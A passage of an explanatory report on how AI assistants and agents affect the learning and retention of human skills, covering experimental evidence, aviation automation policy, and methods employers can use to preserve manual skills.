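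But the lasting benefit went mainly to senior lawyers, who were 0.45 standard deviations ahead. Juniors who had used AI were more likely to do well, but also more likely to do badly, than juniors who had not. The researchers suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before AI help can give them lasting skills. If so, AI improves beginners' skills least reliably, even though it improves their work the most.

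### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what the AI did for people and in what everyone else had instead.

| Study | What the AI supplied | What the others had | Later performance without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Code, fixes or explanations, as people chose | Instructions and web search | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Answers on request | Textbook and notes | Worse |
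| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | Guidance towards an answer | Textbook and notes | About the same |
| Liu and colleagues | Complete solutions on request | No help with the problems | Worse |
| Wiles and colleagues | Help with tasks it could not solve alone | Web search and training | About the same |
| Brosch and colleagues | Anything they asked ChatGPT for | No internet | The same or better |

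How much people learned depended a good deal on what the tool supplied. The two tools in the Turkish school used the same model, so the difference in exam results probably came from the way one of them held back answers. This is the best evidence that design matters, because the researchers assigned the tools instead of letting pupils choose. Help can still teach, though. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, found that maths help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help.

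But withholding the answer isn't enough to make people learn. Wiles and colleagues chose tasks that consultants would get wrong if they copied ChatGPT's answer. The consultants therefore had to contribute something, but they still learned no more than the others.

The timing of the help may matter as well. The law students used AI to understand the rules and then applied them alone, so they still did the part that called for judgement. The Turkish pupils had the chatbot while they practised for the exam. Customer support staff had suggestions throughout, but they also saw how each customer reacted. Tsipursky thinks this feedback may explain why they learned, though he notes that the studies did not test it.

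The difference between the comparison groups probably explains much of the contrast between the results for the German apprentices and Shen and Tamkin's programmers. Both experiments tested people straight after the task, but the apprentices without AI could not look anything up, while the programmers without AI could search the web. Many of the apprentices' tasks were also beyond their training. AI may help people who would otherwise be stuck and hold back people who could have worked out the answer with a little effort. A trainee at work without AI can usually search the web or ask a colleague, which is closer to the programmers' situation.

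How researchers test learning could matter too. Answering questions about a solution you have just seen is easier than producing another one a month later. However, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combined many studies, found no significant difference in effects between types of test, types of task or lengths of study. These explanations are therefore plausible readings of a few experiments, and other differences between the studies could matter more.

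### From chat assistants to agents

The experiments with programmers, pupils, apprentices and consultants all used chat assistants, and the puzzle experiment used a simulated helper. None tested an agent that takes on a whole task and returns the finished work.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, and call their result a lower bound. They have two good reasons. People using the chat assistant had to decide what to ask, and some spent several minutes rereading the instructions and rewriting a question, which may have taught them something. They also ran into some errors. An agent that runs its own code and fixes the errors itself could leave a beginner with almost nothing to work out.

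In their data, though, more delegation did not always go with less learning. The four people who had the assistant write everything scored 39%, while the four who kept asking it to fix their errors scored 24% and took the longest. With such small groups, this difference may mean nothing, but it's possible that someone who studies a finished piece of work learns more than someone who struggles along with constant help. Of the six ways people used the assistant, having it write the code and then questioning it had the highest average score, though only two people did this.

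Reviewing an agent's work might also teach people, especially if they find out what they missed, which helped the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. But the beginners in that experiment missed most of the silent defects. A trainee who cannot tell a good invoice from a bad one will learn little from approving a hundred of them unless someone shows her which approvals were wrong.

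The short length of the experiments is a bigger gap in the evidence than the type of tool they tested. Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about an hour, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI. Nobody in either experiment needed the skill for a job. A trainee who will have to use the Python library Trio every day has more reason to learn it, and more chances to. But she also has deadlines, and she can always let AI do the work. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

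A common objection is that some of these skills are no longer worth learning, just as few people need to do long division. That is probably true of remembering a library's exact commands, which is why Shen and Tamkin left them out of the quiz, but the objection is much less convincing for debugging. Neely adds that calculators and spreadsheets carried out a skill that people already had, while generative AI can do the work before they have learned it. This contrast is too sharp, since plenty of people have used a calculator without mastering long division. But a calculator is almost never wrong, while someone who supervises an agent has to notice its mistakes.

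### Fewer tasks for junior staff

Even a perfect tutor would not help a trainee whose employer no longer gives her the work. IMDA warns that agents will take over entry-level tasks, and some employers say this is happening. At the law firm Quinn Emanuel, junior lawyers used to spend days researching and writing memos, which senior colleagues then used in their arguments. Kercher, a lawyer at the firm, said AI had allowed it to "invert" this process and that Claude wrote better than most of the associates, Fortune reported in December 2025. Writing the memos was also how associates learned to find and weigh cases.

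Junior staff may also have fewer conversations with experienced colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers about how they learn. Most said that learning with AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked about business rules, the project's conventions and the overall design.

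Juniors taking simple questions to AI instead of senior colleagues could be an improvement, since senior staff can then spend their time on questions that AI answers badly. But a senior colleague who hears a simple question may realise that the junior has misunderstood something larger, and misses that chance if an AI answers it instead. These are the developers' own impressions, and nobody tested what they knew.

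There is even less evidence on hiring. The Signal cites a count of 379 job advertisements in learning and development, the profession that trains other staff, in which only 1% (about four) were for junior roles. A single count in one profession cannot show that junior roles used to be more common, or that AI is the reason they are rare.

Companies' own data will not easily fill this gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use at work capture the skills people already have much better than the skills they are forming. A company could therefore see its junior staff produce more every month without knowing whether they could do any of that work without AI. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale.

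Agents may also let junior staff start on harder work. The German apprentices with ChatGPT scored 26 to 31 percentage points higher on tasks beyond their training, and understood the material no less well. A trainee whose agent matches the invoices might spend her first year investigating disputed ones, and learn more from them. But the junior patent lawyers also produced better work with AI's help, and only some of them did well without it afterwards. To find out whether the trainee can do well without the agent, her employer would have to give her a few disputed invoices to investigate without it.

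## Methods for preserving manual skills

An employer can give a trainee a few invoices to handle without the agent to find out whether she can do the work. Regular work without the agent is also the most obvious way for experienced staff to keep their skills. This takes time, so the employer first has to decide which skills are worth that time.

### Choosing which skills to keep

For each task that an agent has taken over, a manager can ask four questions:

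- Must someone do it when the agent is unavailable, and how soon?
- Do people need the skill to judge the agent's work?
- How fast does the skill fade without practice?
- How long would it take to relearn?

A company should keep the skills people need to judge the agent, because they need them every day. A manager could say this about almost any skill, so it helps to name an error that someone without the skill would miss. For other skills, the manager can compare the time needed to relearn a task with the time the company can wait for it. If payments can wait two weeks, written instructions may be enough when relearning takes two days, but someone has to stay in practice if it takes three months.

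An accounts department might answer as follows.

| Task | Needed without the agent? | Needed to judge its work? | Fades | Relearning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the payroll | Within days | Partly | Fast | A week | Two people practise |
| Deciding how to record an unusual purchase | By month end | Yes | Fast | Months | Every reviewer practises |
| Finding out why the accounts and the bank balance disagree | By month end | Yes | Fast | Months | Every reviewer practises |
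| Typing invoice details into the software | Within weeks | No | Slowly | Hours | Keep written instructions |
| Laying out the monthly report | No | No | Slowly | Hours | Let it go |

These are guesses about an imaginary department, and a real department should check them by asking people to do the tasks. Some skills also need to be kept by more people than others. Two people who can run the payroll by hand are enough to cover an outage, but everyone who approves the agent's entries has to know how to record a purchase.

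The speed of fading determines how often people should practise. In the research on partly physical skills, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained after about 6.5 months. If the loss continued at that rate, the share of the gain left after *t* months without practice would be

0.5^(t/6.5)

That is about 90% after one month, 73% after three months and 28% after a year. An accountant with long experience would probably forget more slowly, but mental skills tend to fade faster than physical ones. So monthly practice is a reasonable first guess for a skill that fades fast, and yearly practice is probably too little.

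### What researchers have tested

Few methods for preserving manual skills have been tested in trials with AI, and most of those trials measured how beginners learn or how well people find errors. Nobody seems to have assigned experienced professionals to one of these methods for months and then measured how much skill they kept.

| Method | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | Borrowed from aviation | Lost output |
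| Simulators and recurrent checks | Borrowed from aviation | Building and updating the exercises |
| Rotation between assisted and unassisted work | Seen with AI in colonoscopy, with mixed results | Lost output, and the benefit of AI on unassisted days |
| Recording one's own judgement first | Proposed for agents; effect on retained skill untested | A little time on each decision |
| Delayed or partial help | Tested with AI on learners | Slower work |
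| Feedback on one's own reliance | Related feedback tested once with programmers using an agent | Establishing the right answers |
| Outage drills | Borrowed from aviation and continuity planning | A morning's work |
| Reserved tasks with mentoring | Theory, with indirect support | Senior colleagues' time |

### Scheduled work without AI

Airlines have the most experience with this method. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began encouraging them to let pilots fly by hand, with a safety alert called *Manual Flight Operations*. An analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and the FAA reasoned that continuous use of the autopilot does not reinforce a pilot's manual flying skills. It suggested that pilots practise when their workload was low.

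In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA wanted airlines to encourage pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and possibly entire flights. It said the captain should decide case by case, considering the weather, traffic, time of day, condition of the aircraft, and the crew's experience and tiredness. The FAA advised against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night. It also advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them.

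The FAA repeated this advice in *Flightpath Management* (2022) and asked airlines to plan how pilots regain their skills after an absence. On long flights with extra pilots, some get little time at the controls, so airlines should make sure they practise too. The FAA also describes manual flying as partly mental work, which includes keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next. This matches Casner and colleagues' finding that pilots' navigation and diagnosis had suffered more than their control of the aircraft. Similarly, an accountant who turns off the agent but only retypes its figures gets no practice at working them out.

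None of this advice is binding, and European regulators are more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reports in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) that some airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise flying manually on commercial flights, and to monitor whether those flights become less precise.

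The effect of the American advice is unclear. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general visited nine airlines for *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) and found that two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One restricted it to "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew. Only two of the nine analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and the FAA had not determined whether its 2013 alert had led to more manual flying. The FAA later announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* that it intended to survey airlines about their response to the 2017 alert.

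Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a more recent survey of just over 20 airlines, suggests why permission to practise may not be enough. Respondents wrote that pilots avoid manual flying because they fear that small deviations will show up in the airline's flight data. They also wrote that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, and that many airlines still discourage or prohibit practice on passenger flights. These were individual comments in a small survey, but an office could easily have the same problem. If a manager counts how many invoices each clerk handles, clerks are unlikely to volunteer to process any by hand, because it takes longer.

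There is stronger evidence that practice preserves flying skill than that the FAA's advice has led pilots to practice more. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach, comparing groups with different levels of practice and training, and concluded that automation erodes fine motor skills. Because the study compared existing groups, it cannot show how many hours of practice a pilot needs each month.

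Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as 'autopilot' risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026) reports that researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, working with Lufthansa's flight safety department, recommend a minimum amount of unaided practice for clinicians who use AI. The FAA, by contrast, advises against quotas. A minimum guarantees that people practise at all, but it could also push a pilot to fly by hand in bad weather at the end of the month. That risk is lower in offices, where a colleague can check a payment before it goes out, so a fixed morning of manual work each week is probably better there than leaving practice to whoever has spare time.

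The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has also published a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which includes requirements for maintaining competence. It is an expert consensus, not a trial, and the competence it describes is in using AI tools well, which only partly overlaps with the ability to work without them.

### Simulators and recurrent checks

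The United States requires airline pilots to practise manual flying in a simulator. The FAA adopted the requirement in November 2013 as part of *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. The current text, *Pilots: Extended Envelope Training*, requires pilots to use a full flight simulator to practise manual control during slow flight, an instrument departure and arrival, and the loss of reliable speed readings. They must also practise recovering from stalls and dangerous aircraft positions. They repeat this training every 24 months and practise recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months.

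Another rule, *Pilot qualification: Recent experience*, requires pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which they may do in a simulator. It probably does little to preserve manual skills for the rest of the flight, since it covers only the parts that pilots usually fly by hand already.

A simulator lets people practise rare and dangerous events without risk, but two years is a long time between sessions. At the average rate of loss described earlier, about 8% of what someone had gained would remain after 24 months with no other practice. Pilots practise related skills on ordinary flights, so they should keep much more. An accountant whose agent does all the bookkeeping might not, and a test every two years would mainly show what she had already forgotten.

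People can also learn a particular exercise without learning the skill it is meant to teach. The FAA warns that many manual exercises are so familiar that they may not measure how well a pilot would perform in other situations. The DOT Office of Inspector General cites a NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events both in the predictable form common in training and in less predictable conditions. The study found that what pilots learn in training may not carry over well to real flights. An examiner told the inspectors that most pilots turn on the autopilot as soon as they can during an evaluation, to avoid mistakes.

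An accountant's simulator could be a copy of last year's books with no connection to the bank. A trainer would add a few problems, change them each time and switch off the agent for the whole session. Radiologists could read old scans whose diagnoses are now known. These exercises cost far less than a flight simulator, but someone has to keep them realistic. Halldale quotes the consultant who ran the airline survey as calling simulators "very forgiving", because they lack the tiredness, traffic and surprise of real flights. Practice on last year's books similarly lacks the pressure of dealing with angry suppliers.

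### Rotation between assisted and unassisted work

Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people switch between doing the same task with and without AI. This makes unassisted work a regular part of the job rather than a weekly practice session, so people practise on whatever cases arrive.

Rotation alone does not seem to guarantee that people keep their skills. The Polish endoscopists already worked with AI on some days and without it on others, and their detection rate without it still fell, though the reason is unclear. Doctors at the Japanese centre alternated between rooms with and without AI for three years, and their performance did not decline. Neither study was designed to test rotation or compared different schedules.

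If the problem is that people look less carefully once they get used to a machine's help, several unassisted weeks in a row might work better than alternate days, because they would have time to recover the habit of searching for themselves. This is only a guess, but a hospital with several clinics could test it by assigning each clinic a different schedule.

### Recording one's own judgement first

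Writing down her own answer before opening the agent's proposal helps a clerk check payments and can also keep her in practice. It leaves a record that someone can check later. Mitchell and colleagues also propose asking her short questions at important moments, such as what evidence would change her mind.

Addy Osmani, a software engineer, gives similar advice to people new to his field. In *Agentic Skill Decay* (2026), he recommends forming a hypothesis before prompting an agent, predicting what might fail, reading the changes it makes and occasionally working through a problem by hand. This is one engineer's opinion, not evidence, but the steps take little enough effort to be worth trying.

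The method adds little time because the agent can work while the person thinks, and the client or patient still gets the benefit of AI. However, the person practices only the decision. A clerk who writes down the right account every day may still forget how to close the month's books. She also gets little practice if she writes "same as last month" each time. Her employer could limit the exercise to a few varied cases a day and tell her later which answers were right.

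### Delayed or partial help

An agent can also hold back some of its help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting users decide whether and when to see an AI system's output, so that they can try the task alone first. Or the agent could give only a hint. For example, if the accounts and the bank balance disagree, it might tell the accountant that the difference arose in the second week of March and let her find the cause.

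This method has the best evidence from studies of AI use, but only for learners. The guided tutor in the Turkish school avoided the harm that the ordinary chatbot caused, and people in the puzzle experiment who spent longer on a puzzle before asking for help improved more. An expert already knows how to solve the problem and only needs to retain that skill, so hints may help her less than they help a beginner, or she may need fewer of them.

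Users usually have to ask for this kind of help. Osmani contrasts asking an agent to build a scheduling app with asking it to build the app while teaching you how. He believes most people only do the first, partly because they don't know about the second and partly because they are under pressure to finish quickly. An employer could make hints the default for a few chosen tasks, with a button that reveals the full answer when the work is urgent.

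### Feedback on one's own reliance

People are poor judges of how much skill they have kept. The inspector general describes a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced airline pilots. Eighty per cent said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but the group's average scores when flying with only basic instruments were below the FAA's standards. Beginners misjudge themselves too. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients.

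An employer can give people better feedback by comparing the answers they recorded first with the agent's answers and the correct ones. Suppose the clerk and the agent disagreed on 20 invoices, and later checks show that she was right about 12 and the agent about 8. If she accepted the agent's answer on 16, she gave up a correct answer at least 8 times. She learns much more from this comparison than from the share of proposals she accepted, and the employer can add her results on planted errors.

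Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment found more defects after they learned what they had missed, so feedback can help at least briefly. The main difficulty is finding out who was right, which may take an expert longer than the original task. The airline survey also suggests that if people think their manager will see the results, they may avoid unaided work or enter the agent's answer as their own. As with planted errors, only the person and a trainer should see individual results.

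### Drills for agent outages

In a drill, the company switches off the agent without warning and staff do the agent's most urgent work. An observer records how long each task takes, what people get wrong, and which passwords or instructions they cannot find.

Surprise matters because people can prepare for an announced drill, and the NASA study suggests that success in predictable exercises may not carry over to unexpected problems. But a first drill could easily delay real payments, so the company should start with a practice copy of its systems and have someone ready to turn the agent back on.

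A drill is better for finding lost skills than for preserving them, because one morning a year is too little practice for most skills that fade quickly. If nobody can run the payroll by hand during the drill, the company should add it to the monthly schedule rather than just repeat the drill a year later.

### Reserved tasks and mentoring for junior staff

Junior staff need a different plan because they have no skill to preserve yet. Tsim and colleagues propose a scheme for medical training that puts each task into one of four groups, depending on what the learner can already do:

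- *Substitute:* the AI does a task that the learner cannot yet do or check.
- *Complement:* the learner already has the expertise, and AI extends what she can do.
- *Aid:* AI offers support, but the learner does the reasoning.
- *Non-negotiable:* the learner works with a human expert instead of AI, because the task needs human judgement or because letting AI do it would harm her development too much.

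The agent could type invoice details for the trainee in the accounts department from the start. She and a mentor might match invoices to orders without the agent until she can explain why a total is wrong. She could then investigate disputed invoices with the agent's support. A mentor should decide which tasks belong in each group and change the groups as she learns, since beginners who overestimate their skills will hand over the wrong tasks.

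Nobody has tested this scheme, and its weak point is the substitute group. If a trainee cannot check a task, she will miss the agent's errors on it, so someone else has to check it. Some indirect evidence supports reserving tasks early on. The junior patent lawyers who used AI did not reliably keep its benefits, while their senior colleagues did. Airbus made a similar choice in 2014, announcing that pilots learning to fly its new A350 would fly manually in their first simulator session, before using the automation.

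The mentor also has to look at how the trainee works. Richardson and colleagues propose "process audits", which would examine whether a person makes attempts, meets difficulties and revises, instead of judging only the result. In an office, the mentor could ask to see the explanations the trainee rejected before finding the right one. This takes a lot of senior colleagues' time, which may be the time the company most wants agents to free up.

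### What practice costs

Work without the agent is slower, and the loss grows as agents improve. If the agent makes a task *s* times faster and people do a share *q* of the cases by hand, the total time rises by

q(s − 1)

Suppose an invoice takes ten minutes by hand and two with the agent, so *s* is 5. If clerks do 5% of the invoices by hand, the department needs 20% more time than if the agent handled them all. If a better agent cuts the two minutes to 30 seconds, *s* is 20, and the same 5% nearly doubles the total time, though from a much lower base. A fixed number of hours is therefore a better target than a fixed share of the work. The company can also choose harder cases, since clerks probably learn more from an hour on five difficult invoices than from an hour on six routine ones.

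Users may also dislike the methods that protect them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people prefer systems that do not reduce their over-reliance. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 professional writers. Those who saw AI as a rival reported doing more to maintain their skills, while those who saw it as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction. Writers who strongly held both views reported high productivity and a lot of skill maintenance, but they were less satisfied than those who saw AI only as a collaborator. The survey relied on self-reports at one point in time, so it can't show that seeing AI as a rival protects anyone's skills. It does suggest that employers should not expect people to welcome working without the agent, and should set aside paid time for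 practice.

The most serious objection to practicing without AI is that it may put someone else at risk. At the rates in the colonoscopy studies, a doctor working without AI would find adenomas in about six fewer patients per hundred. Most of the missed growths would be very small, but a patient could still reasonably object to being used for practice, as could a client whose tax return was used that way.

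Employers can avoid much of this risk by having people do the work first and use the AI afterwards. A radiologist can read a scan alone, then see the AI's result before she signs the report. An accountant can prepare a payment by hand and have the agent check it. Both get practice, and the patient or client still benefits from the AI. This is harder during a live colonoscopy, where the doctor has to find a growth while the camera is passing it, so recorded examinations are safer for practice. Unaided work on real patients is easier to justify if the hospital would otherwise have no one who could work during an outage or notice what the AI misses.

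### Letting some skills go

Aviation may also be a misleading model for ordinary offices. EASA notes that airlines sometimes fly aircraft whose automatic systems are out of order, but an accounts department can usually wait for its agent or pay for a second one from another supplier. If people need a manual skill only during outages, a backup agent may be cheaper than years of practice.

A second agent is less useful as a replacement for human judgement. It may make the same mistakes as the first, and when the two disagree, someone has to decide which is right. It also won't help if both depend on the same bank connection or cloud service and that service fails. So the argument for letting manual skills lapse is strong for typing and formatting, reasonable for payroll if the backup works, and weak for deciding how to record an unusual purchase.

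A company that lets a skill lapse should do so deliberately. It can write down the procedure while someone still remembers it, note who last did the task, and ask the four questions again when the agent or the law changes. If it later needs the skill, it will at least know how long relearning should take.
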